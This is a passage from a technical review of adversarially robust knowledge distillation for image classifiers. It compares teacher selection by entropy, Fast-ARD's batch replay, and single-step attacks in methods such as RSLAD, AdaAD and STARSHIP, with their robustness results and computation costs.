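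Both teachers are confident on inputs with u. The "bad" teacher also recognises v, while the "good" teacher assigns each class a probability of 0.5 on inputs with v. The "bad" teacher is the better classifier, and is called bad only because of its effect on this student.

The two teachers give the student different gradients. On an input with v, the student has no signal to use and gives the correct class a probability of about 0.5. The gradient on the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with the good teacher and about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 with the bad one. The student can match the bad teacher only by memorising that input's noise.

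Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student learns u from either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's robust error on new inputs that carry u approaches zero. With the bad teacher, the student also memorises noise from at least one training input, which an attacker can exploit, and its robust error stays at about 50% or more. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way, because ordinary labels assign all the probability to one class.

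The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. It requires the number of values in each patch to be at least roughly the square of the number of training inputs. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2.5 billion values per patch, but a whole image has only 3,072. The theorem also assumes only a few unlearnable inputs, whereas a ResNet-18 has thousands. Its training attacks change only the signal patch, but its test attacks can change any patch, so the student never trains against the changes that defeat it. The experiments with shuffled labels and altered training sets are stronger evidence about real networks.

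### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The theory suggests choosing a robust teacher that is uncertain about the images its student cannot learn. Training 60 networks to find those images would take far too long, so Lee and Chung use one PGD-trained network with the student's architecture and take the training images it misclassifies under PGD-10. They average each candidate teacher's entropy on the attacked copies of these images and prefer the teacher with the highest average.

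Across 19 published CIFAR-10 teachers, the entropy of the teacher's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy was a poor predictor and, if anything, the correlation was negative. Choosing a teacher by its entropy makes sense only among teachers that are already robust, because a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has the highest possible entropy, 2.30, and teaches the student nothing.

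The effect also depends on the perturbation budget. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-18 student with four teachers, whose entropy on the unlearnable images appears in the column headings:

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Entropy 1.91 | Entropy 1.58 | Entropy 0.87 | Entropy 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
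| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

The choice of teacher hardly matters at 2/255, where there are almost no unlearnable images, but it makes a difference of nearly 14 points at 8/255.

The teacher can also matter more than the distillation method. Lee and Chung tested ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM, each with a low-entropy teacher and a high-entropy one. At the end of training, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 40.68% with the low-entropy teacher and 50.59% with the high-entropy teacher. The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beat the best method with the low-entropy one.

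Keeping the best checkpoint would close a little over half of the 12.5-point gap. Robust test accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the low-entropy teacher and 0.53 points with the other. Adding these drops back to the final PGD-20 scores gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%.

All these results come from distillation with multi-step attacks or no attacks. The closest evidence on single-step training comes from CIFAR-100 tests by Maroto and colleagues, who used it for the teacher. A student trained with PGD-7 scored 23.44% under AutoAttack with a teacher trained by FGSM-RS, about a point less than with their PGD-7-trained teacher. Averaging the outputs of four FGSM-RS teachers, which together need about as much training computation as one PGD-7 teacher, eliminated that difference. A teacher that takes less computation to train can therefore work well, at least when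 the student trains against a strong attack.

It is an open question whether the entropy rule holds for a student trained with single-step attacks. A confident teacher might make catastrophic overfitting more likely, or the collapse might occur regardless of the teacher and hide its effect. One could test this by training the same student with N-FGSM from high- and low-entropy teachers, using several seeds and budgets. Measuring FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy after every epoch would distinguish a sudden collapse from gradual robust overfitting, and AutoAttack scores for the best and last checkpoints would show how much of the damage early stopping can prevent. The selection rule requires a full PGD training run for each student architecture, so a fast method would also need to find the unlearnable images with a network that takes less compute to train.

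## Batch replay inside distillation

Goldblum and colleagues published a faster version of ARD alongside the original in 2019. Fast-ARD replaces ARD's ten-step attack with the batch replay of free adversarial training, so each pass through the student updates both its weights and the perturbation. The target is still the teacher's output on the clean image.

### Fast-ARD step by step

With the default λ = 1, which leaves the true label out of the training loss, Fast-ARD works as follows:

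1. Set the perturbation δ to zero, once, before training begins.
2. Take the next batch of images x and compute the teacher's soft labels T(x) on the clean images.
3. Run the student forward and backward on x + δ. This gives a weight gradient and an image gradient.
4. Move δ one step along the sign of the image gradient and project it back into the budget.
5. Update the student's weights with the gradient of t² · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) from step 3, so this update uses the perturbation from before step 4.
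6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the batch has had m passes, then return to step 2 without resetting δ.
7. Stop after 200/m epochs.

Goldblum and colleagues also divide the epochs in the learning rate schedule by m. Ordinary distillation cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, so Fast-ARD with m = 8 cuts it at epochs 12.5 and 18.75 and stops at epoch 25. The student makes as many weight updates as in a 200-epoch run, but after the last cut it goes through the data only about six times.

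The published algorithm places the teacher's output inside the replay loop, but that output depends on neither δ nor the student's weights, so the teacher can run once per batch and all m replays can reuse the result. An ordinary 200-epoch run needs 200 teacher passes per image, while Fast-ARD then needs 50 with m = 4 and 25 with m = 8. Fast-ARD needs to store soft labels only for the current batch.

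The teacher's targets can be reused exactly during replay, even if its batch normalisation uses averages from the current batch. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the target for an image then varies with the other images in the batch and with random cropping and flipping. Replay keeps all of these fixed, so the target doesn't change.

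### One backward pass and two losses

The published description of Fast-ARD is inconsistent about which loss the attack uses. In the algorithm, the attack increases the cross-entropy with the true label, while the weight update reduces the KL divergence from the teacher. But according to the text, both gradients come from the same backward pass, which can differentiate only one loss.

Attacks on the cross-entropy and the KL divergence can move the image in opposite directions. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher assigns "car" a probability of 0.80 on a clean picture of a car, while the student assigns it 0.90 on the perturbed copy. At a temperature of 1, the gradient on the student's car logit is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 for the cross-entropy and 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10 for the KL divergence. An attack on the cross-entropy therefore lowers the student's confidence in the correct class, while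 an attack on the KL divergence raises it by moving every pixel the opposite way. The two attacks agree only when the student is less confident than the teacher.

Training times suggest that Fast-ARD uses the same loss for the attack and the student update. If a backward pass to the pixels takes as long as a forward pass, and a backward pass that also computes weight gradients takes twice as long, then computing a separate gradient for the attack would make each student update a third longer. Training with Fast-ARD took almost exactly as long as ordinary distillation, so the attack probably uses the gradient of the KL divergence that trains the student.

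The size of the attack step is also unclear. Free training moves each pixel by the whole budget in each step. Goldblum and colleagues use steps of 2/255 in their ten-step attacks but give no separate value for Fast-ARD. With m = 4, the attack takes only three steps on the current images before the last weight update. If each step were 2/255, a pixel whose perturbation was +8/255 after the previous batch could get no lower than +2/255, even if the strongest attack required −8/255.

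In later work on free training, *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) found that using a larger attack step and starting from a normally trained network were particularly effective. The paper's own architecture was about four points more robust than previously published results but only about one point more robust than ordinary networks trained with these changes, so the changes seem to account for about three points of the gain. Both would be easy to add to Fast-ARD.

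### Results for MobileNetV2

Goldblum and colleagues tested Fast-ARD on CIFAR-10 with a MobileNetV2 student and a TRADES-trained WideResNet teacher, which scored 56.61% under PGD-20. The times are for one graphics card:

| Training of the MobileNetV2 | Teacher | Clean | PGD-20 | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, m = 4 | No | 82.63% | 23.13% | – |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | Yes | 83.51% | 37.07% | 5.15 |
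| Free, m = 8 | No | 72.30% | 27.96% | – |
| Fast-ARD, m = 8 | Yes | 76.38% | 36.85% | 5.10 |
| Distillation on clean images | Yes | 85.60% | 21.69% | 5.13 |
| PGD-10 training | No | 80.50% | 46.90% | 41.09 |
| ARD, ten-step attack | Yes | 82.63% | 50.42% | 41.06 |

Adding the teacher to free training raised robust accuracy by 13.9 points with m = 4 and by 8.9 points with m = 8. In ten-step training, the teacher added only 3.5 points, so it helped much more when the attack was weak. Clean-image distillation and free training with m = 4 each reached little more than 20% robust accuracy alone, but 37% when combined.

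Fast-ARD took an eighth as long as full ARD but was more than 13 points less robust. It was also about ten points less robust than PGD-10 training without a teacher. The teacher therefore recovered much, but not all, of the robustness lost to replay.

Ten-step ARD needs eleven student passes per update and Fast-ARD needs one, but the speedup is only eightfold because ARD's attack passes do not compute weight gradients. Under the assumptions above, an attack pass takes two units of time and a training pass takes three, so the expected ratio is (10 × 2 + 3)/3 = 7.7.

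Reusing the teacher's output did not clearly shorten the reported training times. Clean-image distillation needs a new teacher output for every update, yet it took no longer than Fast-ARD, and doubling m saved only three minutes. The teacher added no measurable time in full ARD either, so the reported times may leave out most of the teacher's computation.

### Why replay works poorly here

The free-training baseline is unusually weak. Shafahi and colleagues had used free training with m = 8 to bring a WideResNet to 46.82% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above their PGD-trained network. The free-trained MobileNetV2 finished 19 points below its PGD-trained counterpart. PGD training brought both architectures to about 46%, so a MobileNetV2 can be about as robust as a WideResNet under PGD-20.

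One likely reason is that the student went through the data too few times. Raising m from 4 to 8 halves the number of epochs. This change lowered the MobileNetV2's clean accuracy by ten points without a teacher and by seven with one, but lowered the WideResNet's by less than two.

Vaishnavi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a ResNet-50 with free training and m = 8. Doubling the run from 48 to 96 epochs raised clean accuracy from 71.28% to 77.74% and accuracy under a 50-step Auto-PGD attack from 41.53% to 45.20%. If Fast-ARD benefits in the same way, doubling its run would still take only a quarter as much time as full ARD. Goldblum and colleagues report only standard-length runs.

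In free training, raising m increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy. In Fast-ARD, m = 8 gave about the same robustness as m = 4, but clean accuracy was seven points lower. The stronger attack at m = 8 may have increased robustness about as much as the shorter run reduced it.

### Tests with other attacks

Goldblum and colleagues also ran four other attacks on the networks trained with m = 4. MI-FGSM is a multi-step attack that follows a running average of past gradients, and DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary. The last column gives accuracy under PGD-20 with 100 random restarts:

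| Training of the MobileNetV2 | MI-FGSM, 20 steps | DeepFool | PGD-1000 | PGD-20, restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, m = 4 | 30.60% | 41.09% | 22.23% | 22.94% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | 44.78% | 60.03% | 36.01% | 36.88% |
| PGD-10 training | 50.82% | 57.74% | 46.51% | 46.79% |
| ARD | 55.16% | 64.61% | 49.98% | 50.30% |

Fast-ARD scored at least 13 points higher than free training under every attack. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its score by only one point, and using 100 restarts lowered it by 0.2 points, so stopping the attack too early does not explain its PGD-20 score.

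Fast-ARD beat PGD-10 training by two points under DeepFool but trailed it by ten under PGD-20, so the ranking depends on the attack. All these attacks use the student's own gradients, and none would reliably expose gradient masking. AutoAttack did not yet exist. In later AutoAttack tests on other networks, free training scored well below PGD training.

The evidence for Fast-ARD is also narrow. It comes from one student architecture, one teacher and one dataset, with no reported variation between runs. The gains over free training are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 0.2-point difference between m = 4 and m = 8 could be.

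### Clean-image distillation in the same time

Fast-ARD took the same time as clean-image distillation from the same teacher and produced a student with 15 points higher robust accuracy and two points lower clean accuracy. A MobileNetV2 distilled on clean images from a PGD-trained ResNet-18 was more robust than the Fast-ARD student, with 38.21% robust accuracy compared with 37.07%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 76.86% compared with 83.51%. This result contradicts Goldblum and colleagues' claim that the Fast-ARD student was more robust than any MobileNetV2 they had trained by clean-image distillation.

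The choice of teacher could therefore matter as much as replay. With full ARD, the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet produced almost equally robust students, at 50.22% and 50.42%. When the students were distilled on clean images, the ResNet-18's was 16.5 points more robust. Fast-ARD's attack is weaker than ARD's, so it may depend more on the robustness transferred through clean images. The ResNet-18 might therefore have been a better teacher for Fast-ARD, but Goldblum and colleagues tested it only with the WideResNet.

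Even the choice of teacher checkpoint can change the result. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, students distilled on clean images reached nearly 40% robust accuracy with the teacher from epoch 20, but 0% with the teacher from epoch 200. The paper links the drop to robust overfitting in the teacher. With the teacher from epoch 100, matching logits instead of softmax probabilities changed the result by 25 points. The 21.69% in the comparison with Fast-ARD therefore comes from a method that is very sensitive to its settings, and a better-chosen teacher might have removed much of the gap.

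Vaishnavi and colleagues also compared free training with their own clean-image method, which matches the teacher's second-to-last layer. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean | Auto-PGD | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, m = 8, 48 epochs | 71.28% | 41.53% | 29 |
| Layer matching, VGG11 teacher | 76.17% | 49.30% | 30 |
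| Layer matching, ResNet-18 teacher | 80.32% | 48.67% | 32 |
| PGD-7 training, fast schedule | 83.73% | 50.47% | 193 |

In about half an hour, layer matching came within two points of the robustness of PGD-7 training, while free training fell nine points short. These times exclude training the teacher. With that included, layer matching took about as long as free training but still produced the better network.

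The results depended heavily on what the student matched. In a separate test, Vaishnavi and colleagues limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel. Students that matched the teacher's soft labels reached 20.89% with the VGG11 teacher and 2.83% with the ResNet-18 teacher, while students that matched the second-to-last layer reached 47.24% and 46.18%, respectively. However, the ResNet-50 student is larger than its ResNet-18 teacher, so these results are weak evidence about small students such as MobileNetV2.

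### Replay with a teacher in later work

Fast-ARD appears to have no published replication. Later studies of robust distillation usually use full ARD as their baseline. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, for example, tests ARD and four of its successors, none of which uses replay.

The closest later test used language models and measured ordinary accuracy instead of robustness. *FreeLB* (2019) introduced a training method of the same name that perturbs embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. Like free training, FreeLB gets weight gradients from its attack passes with almost no extra computation. But it adds them up and updates the weights only after all the attack steps are finished, as YOPO does, so the attack never combines gradients from different versions of the network.

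Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, combined FreeLB with distillation. The teacher was RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, and the student was DistilRoBERTa, with 82 million. The average scores on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, were as follows:

| Training of DistilRoBERTa | GLUE average |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.78 |
| FreeLB | 80.01 |
| FreeLB with distillation | 80.06 |
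| Distillation | 80.77 |
| MATE-KD | 82.64 |

FreeLB and distillation each helped on their own, but combining them scored 0.7 points lower than distillation alone. Most of that drop came from two tasks, one on whether a sentence is grammatical and the other on whether one text follows from another.

Rashid and colleagues attribute the failure to FreeLB using the student's output to build its attack. The teacher also cannot process the perturbed input, because the two networks have different embeddings. Their method, MATE-KD, replaces some words instead, so both networks can process the altered text. They train a separate language model to choose the replacements that make the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. AdaAD's attack similarly maximizes this difference on images.

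This explanation does not easily extend to images. ARD also builds its attack from the student's output and takes its target from the clean input, yet its teacher improves robustness. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. An image student trained with replay can still gain a lot of robustness from a teacher, whereas the language students were evaluated only on their accuracy on unaltered text, which distillation already improved without an attack.

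## Single-step attacks inside distillation

Fast-ARD saves time by replaying each batch, so the student goes through the data fewer times. The alternative is to attack every new batch with a single gradient step, as FGSM-RS and N-FGSM do without a teacher. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap*, say they are the first to test this approach. Their paper mainly presents a distillation method called STARSHIP, but it also includes single-step versions of IAD, RSLAD and AdaAD.

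### The attack

Let S and T be the student's and teacher's probabilities, as before. The attack draws a random change δ₀ for the image x and computes

δ = Π( δ₀ + α · sign( ∇KL( T(x) ‖ S(x + δ₀) ) ) )

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ₀. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on the clean image to get T(x).
2. Run the student forward and backward on x + δ₀ to get the gradient of the KL divergence.
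3. Move every pixel by α along the sign of its gradient and clip the total change to the budget. The N-FGSM version leaves out the clipping.
4. Train the student on x + δ with the distillation method's usual loss.

The random start is essential here. If the student already matches the teacher on the clean image, the gradient of the KL divergence is zero there, so an attack starting from it would not move. An attack on the true label doesn't have this problem.

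The starting point can also determine the direction of the attack. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher and the student both give a clean picture of a car a probability of 0.80 for "car". Suppose also that the student's car logit, relative to the other logit, falls by 0.2 for each brightness level added to one pixel. The budget is 8 levels and the step is 10. From a start at +1, the student's probability is 0.77, below the teacher's, so an attack that increases the KL divergence lowers it further and ends at +8 with 0.45. From a start at −1, the probability is 0.83, so the attack raises it and ends at −8 with 0.95. The student misclassifies only the first image. An attack on the cross-entropy would have reached that image from both starts. PGD on the KL divergence can also raise the correct class's probability for the same reason, so the problem is not specific to single-step attacks.

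The single-step version of AdaAD replaces T(x) with T(x + δ₀) in the attack, which then has to differentiate through both networks.

Some distillation methods don't have a direct single-step version. *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) introduced DARWIN, which also trains the student on the intermediate images that a multi-step attack produces before the final one. A single-step attack has no intermediate images, so that part of the loss disappears.

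### What STARSHIP adds

Most distillation methods compare the teacher and student one image at a time, but STARSHIP also compares statistics of whole batches. Dong and colleagues measured how much more a network's internal features vary on attacked images than on clean ones, and found that robust accuracy falls almost linearly as this gap grows. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 14% for their teacher and 36% for a student trained with RSLAD.

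STARSHIP starts from AdaAD's training loss, with a weight of 0.8 on attacked images and 0.2 on clean ones, and adds three terms:

- The first matches the covariance of the student's features to that of the teacher's. Covariance describes which features rise and fall together across the images in a batch.
- The second matches the Gram matrices of the two networks' predictions. A Gram matrix records how similar the predictions are for each pair of images. If a network gives two images probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), their entry is proportional to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.
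- The third pulls the student's own statistics for attacked images towards those for clean images.

The standard version attacks the student as RSLAD does, and a version called Ada-STARSHIP uses AdaAD's attack. With ten attack steps, Dong and colleagues measured these AutoAttack accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 |
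| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARD | 49.40% | 48.44% | 26.02% | 30.94% |
| IAD | 49.09% | 48.53% | 26.22% | 32.63% |
| RSLAD | 51.36% | 50.38% | 27.52% | 32.18% |
| AdaAD | 52.36% | 49.49% | 27.46% | 32.24% |
| STARSHIP | 53.78% | 51.85% | 29.30% | 33.18% |
| Ada-STARSHIP | 54.47% | 52.62% | 28.28% | 32.74% |

Without the three extra terms, the ResNet-18 reached 51.27% on CIFAR-10, so the terms together added 2.5 points. Penalising the student's variances directly instead of matching them to the teacher's gave only 51.96%. AdaAD's attack improved STARSHIP on CIFAR-10 but made it worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

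A table in the supplement by Dong and colleagues lists STARSHIP's CIFAR-100 score as 27.46%. This is probably a copying error, because 27.46% is AdaAD's score in the main paper and several other tables list STARSHIP's as 29.30%.

### Accuracy with one attack step

The single-step tests use CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 teacher, which scores 61.03% under AutoAttack. These are the AutoAttack accuracies of the ResNet-18 student:

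| Training | Ten steps | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | GradAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAD | 49.09% | 46.11% | 46.21% | 46.62% |
| RSLAD | 51.36% | 48.30% | 48.71% | 48.69% |
| AdaAD | 52.36% | 49.74% | 50.22% | 50.35% |
| STARSHIP | 53.78% | 50.58% | 51.06% | 51.22% |
| Ada-STARSHIP | 54.47% | 51.14% | 51.90% | 51.83% |

Switching from a ten-step attack to FGSM-RS lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 to 3.3 points but did not change the ranking of the methods. Clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. For RSLAD, it rose from 84.42% to 85.16%.

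GradAlign recovered 0.4 to 0.7 points of the loss but took about twice as long for every method except IAD, which took 1.6 times as long. N-FGSM recovered nearly as much with no extra time, so GradAlign had little advantage at this budget.

The MobileNetV2 student lost slightly more than the ResNet-18 with most methods. With N-FGSM, RSLAD fell from 50.38% to 46.69% and AdaAD from 49.49% to 47.37%, which put AdaAD ahead of RSLAD. STARSHIP reached 48.65% and Ada-STARSHIP 49.17%.

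These losses are much smaller than the 13 points that Fast-ARD lost under PGD-20, although the networks, teachers and tests differ. Running a new single-step attack on every batch therefore looks like a better way to speed up distillation than replay, but nobody appears to have compared the two under the same conditions.

The teacher roughly compensated for the weaker attack. Without a teacher, multi-step training brought a ResNet-18 to 47.68% with PGD and 48.88% with TRADES in Dong and colleagues' tests. Single-step RSLAD falls between those scores, and the other methods except IAD do better. However, the teacher had learned from generated images that the networks without a teacher never saw. The comparison also leaves out single-step training without a teacher, so we can't tell from it how much the teacher adds when the attack is weak.

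The small differences in the table are uncertain because each method used a single random seed. Ten runs of ten-step STARSHIP with different data splits had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, but single-step training often varies more.

### Where the operations go

In distillation, cutting the attack from ten steps to one doesn't necessarily reduce the teacher's computation, so training may not become several times as fast. Goldblum and colleagues counted 13.3 billion operations in one forward pass on a CIFAR image for a WideResNet-34-10, 1.1 billion for a ResNet-18 and 0.187 billion for a MobileNetV2.

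Suppose a forward and backward pass together take three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. With ten attack steps, RSLAD runs 12 forward and backward passes through the student and one forward pass through the teacher. With a MobileNetV2 student, this takes 12 × 3 × 0.187 + 13.3 = 20.0 billion operations per image. With one attack step, RSLAD runs only three forward and backward passes through the student, for a total of 3 × 3 × 0.187 + 13.3 = 15.0 billion. Removing nine of the ten attack steps therefore saves only a quarter of the operations, because the teacher accounts for 89% of what remains.

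The same calculation gives very different savings for other combinations:

| Method | Student | Ten steps, billions | One step, billions | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSLAD | MobileNetV2 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 25% |
| RSLAD | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 23.2 | 56% |
| AdaAD | MobileNetV2 | 432.3 | 68.2 | 84% |
| AdaAD | ResNet-18 | 465.2 | 76.4 | 84% |

AdaAD benefits most from switching to a single-step attack because each attack step removed also saves a forward and backward pass through the teacher. But even with one step, AdaAD needs more operations than RSLAD does with ten.

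The WideResNet-28-10 in the STARSHIP tests has four blocks per stage, one fewer than the WideResNet-34-10 teacher in this calculation. The smaller network should need about a fifth fewer operations, which would raise RSLAD's savings slightly.

### Measured training times

Dong and colleagues measured the average time per epoch for single-step training on one A100 graphics card. FGSM-RS and N-FGSM took the same time with a ResNet-18, so they share a column:

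| Training | ResNet-18, FGSM-RS or N-FGSM | ResNet-18, GradAlign | MobileNetV2, N-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAD | 68 s | 106 s | 77 s |
| RSLAD | 42 s | 85 s | 51 s |
| AdaAD | 112 s | 230 s | 126 s |
| STARSHIP | 50 s | 97 s | 61 s |
| Ada-STARSHIP | 121 s | 247 s | 138 s |

The time differences between methods give an estimate of how long one run of the teacher takes. IAD needs one more forward run of the teacher than RSLAD and took 26 seconds longer with either student. AdaAD needs two more forward runs and one backward run than RSLAD, and took 70 to 75 seconds longer. If a backward run to the pixels takes as long as a forward run, each run takes 23 to 25 seconds. These similar estimates suggest that the teacher accounts for more than half of RSLAD's 42 seconds.

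STARSHIP's time does not fit this pattern. Its loss requires the teacher's output on the attacked image as well as the clean one, so it should take at least 23 seconds longer than RSLAD. It took only 8 seconds longer, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The MobileNetV2 was slower to train than the ResNet-18 with every method, although one pass through it needs only a sixth as many operations. Excluding the teacher's time, RSLAD takes roughly 17 seconds with the ResNet-18 and 26 seconds with the MobileNetV2. This is probably because MobileNetV2 splits its convolutions into many small operations that do little arithmetic per value read from memory, so a large graphics card spends much of its time waiting for data. Operation counts also leave out fixed work such as loading and cropping images.

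The operation count therefore probably understates how much time a single step saves with a MobileNetV2. The paper gives no ten-step times, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. If an attack pass takes two-thirds as long as a training pass, nine more attack steps would add about 40 seconds to RSLAD with a ResNet-18 and 60 seconds with a MobileNetV2. A single step would then roughly halve the training time with either model.

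By this estimate, ten-step RSLAD would take about 80 seconds per epoch with a ResNet-18, less than the 112 seconds that single-step AdaAD takes. It was also more robust, at 51.36% compared with 50.22% for AdaAD with N-FGSM. With a MobileNetV2, it led by three points. Keeping the teacher out of the attack may therefore be a better way to save time than reducing the number of attack steps.

GradAlign also adds more time when the attack uses the teacher. The penalty added 38 to 47 seconds to the methods that attack only the student and 118 to 126 seconds to AdaAD and Ada-STARSHIP, whose attacks also use the teacher, probably because the image gradients in the penalty then pass through both models.

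### Storing the teacher's outputs

RSLAD and ARD use the teacher's output only on clean images, so they can store it instead of running the teacher during training. Without the teacher, RSLAD with a MobileNetV2 needs 6.7 billion operations per image with ten steps and 1.7 billion with one. Using one step therefore reduces the operations by three-quarters, compared with a quarter when the teacher runs. Based on the measured times, storing the outputs might shorten RSLAD's epoch with a ResNet-18 from 42 seconds to less than 20.

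The earliest ARD experiments may have stored the teacher's logits before training. Goldblum and colleagues mention doing so, and it would explain why distilling a WideResNet into a MobileNetV2 on clean images took them only an eighth as long as PGD-10 training. If the teacher ran during training, the operation count suggests that distillation should take more than twice as long as PGD-10 training, because the teacher alone needs more operations than all eleven student passes.

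Random cropping and flipping can produce 162 versions of each CIFAR image, so storing the outputs for all of them saves time only if at least six 30-epoch training runs reuse the stored outputs.

A simpler option is to choose the random crops and flips in advance and store only the teacher's outputs for those images. For 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, the file holds 30 × 50,000 × 10 probabilities, or 60 MB at four bytes each. The first run saves no time, but later runs with other students or settings can reuse the file as long as they use the same crops and flips.

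AdaAD, IAD and STARSHIP cannot store all their targets. They need the teacher's output on attacked images, which change whenever the student's weights change.

### Whether soft labels prevent catastrophic overfitting

None of the single-step students in these tables collapsed. Their lowest AutoAttack accuracy is 45.53%, for IAD with a MobileNetV2. AutoAttack matters here because soft labels can produce misleading results under simpler attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that label smoothing weakens most gradient-based attacks without making the network reliably robust. Attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points broke the smoothed networks.

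The lack of collapse at 8/255 is weak evidence that soft labels help, because the students in the STARSHIP tests might have remained robust with ordinary labels too. In 30-epoch runs without a teacher, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM-RS failed only at budgets above 9/255. N-FGSM and GradAlign also work at 8/255 without a teacher.

Wong and colleagues noted that some learning rate schedules and numbers of epochs also make a collapse more likely. Dong and colleagues used a cyclic schedule with a peak of 0.1, but they do not report the number of epochs, the size of the single attack step or whether they kept the best checkpoint. Any of these could explain why their students stayed robust.

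There appear to be no published tests of single-step distillation with larger perturbation budgets in training. Dong and colleagues attacked a finished STARSHIP student with PGD at 16/255, and it classified 23.19% of images correctly. But that student had been trained with ten-step attacks at 8/255, so the result doesn't show whether single-step training would work at 16/255.

### Evidence from training without a teacher

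Softening the labels does not by itself prevent collapse. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4 in plain FGSM training at 8/255, and all three runs collapsed. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM-RS with the same smoothing still varied widely between seeds.

A teacher's labels might work better than smoothed labels because they carry information about each image. In multi-step distillation, Zi and colleagues found that a robust teacher's outputs were much more useful than smoothed labels, which were in turn more useful than a normally trained teacher's outputs. But they measured the student's robustness, and labels that improve robustness do not necessarily keep a single-step attack effective.

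The most direct experiment on soft labels and catastrophic overfitting comes from Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. They studied sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. Their soft labels came from a moving average of the network's own past predictions. On CIFAR-10, with up to 20 changed pixels, they measured these accuracies under a sparse version of AutoAttack:

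| Single-step training | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary labels | 0.0% |
| Ordinary labels with N-FGSM noise | 0.3% |
| Soft labels | 29.3% |
| Soft labels with N-FGSM noise | 43.8% |

Soft labels prevented the collapse in these runs, but noise alone did not. Training with a loss that mixed clean and attacked images but kept ordinary labels reached only 2.6%. The soft-label method also weights images according to the network's confidence, so the labels may explain only part of the effect.

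When Zhong and colleagues combined soft labels and noise with a TRADES loss, the network reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, while the best 20-step training took over five hours to reach 65.5%. The TRADES loss uses the network's output on the clean image as the target for its output on the attacked image, much as RSLAD uses the teacher's output on the clean image.

These results for sparse attacks may not carry over to the more common attacks that change every pixel slightly. Single-step training with sparse attacks fails mainly because the attack chooses the wrong pixels, and GradAlign does not solve this problem. GradAlign does work with the more common attacks, without soft labels.

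Zhong and colleagues also prove that soft labels tighten a bound on how fast the loss under attack can change as the weights change. Let L be the greatest rate at which any logit can change with the weights. The bound is 2L multiplied by the total target probability of the classes whose predicted probability rises. If only the correct class's probability rises, the bound is 2L with an ordinary label and 1.6L with a soft label that assigns that class 0.80. The theorem covers changes in the weights, so it does not show that the loss is nearly linear in the pixels, which FGSM requires. Their bound on how fast the weight gradient changes does not depend on the labels.

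### Why a collapse remains possible

A student can match soft labels at the points used in training and still be wrong between them. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the network's margin after a change of δ was 1 − δ + δ²/8. With two classes, a margin of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for the correct class. Suppose the teacher also gives the correct class 0.73 on the clean image. If the single-step attack starts at δ = 1, it ends at δ = 8, where the margin is 1 again. Both terms of RSLAD's loss are then zero, although the student gives the correct class a probability of only 0.27 at δ = 4. Other random starts can produce a nonzero loss, but matching the soft label at the training points is not enough to detect the error.

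Distillation could still make a collapse less likely, because RSLAD trains the student to give the same output on the clean and attacked images, much as the penalties in GAT and NuAT do without a teacher. If a distilled student avoided collapse at a budget where FGSM-RS normally fails, this matching could be the cause, whether or not the labels were soft.

GradAlign's small benefit in the STARSHIP tests is consistent with a smoother loss. GradAlign improved on FGSM-RS by at most 0.7 points, compared with 4.9 points in Pan and Yao's tests without a teacher. But FGSM-RS was unstable in the benchmark, and the training settings differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation.

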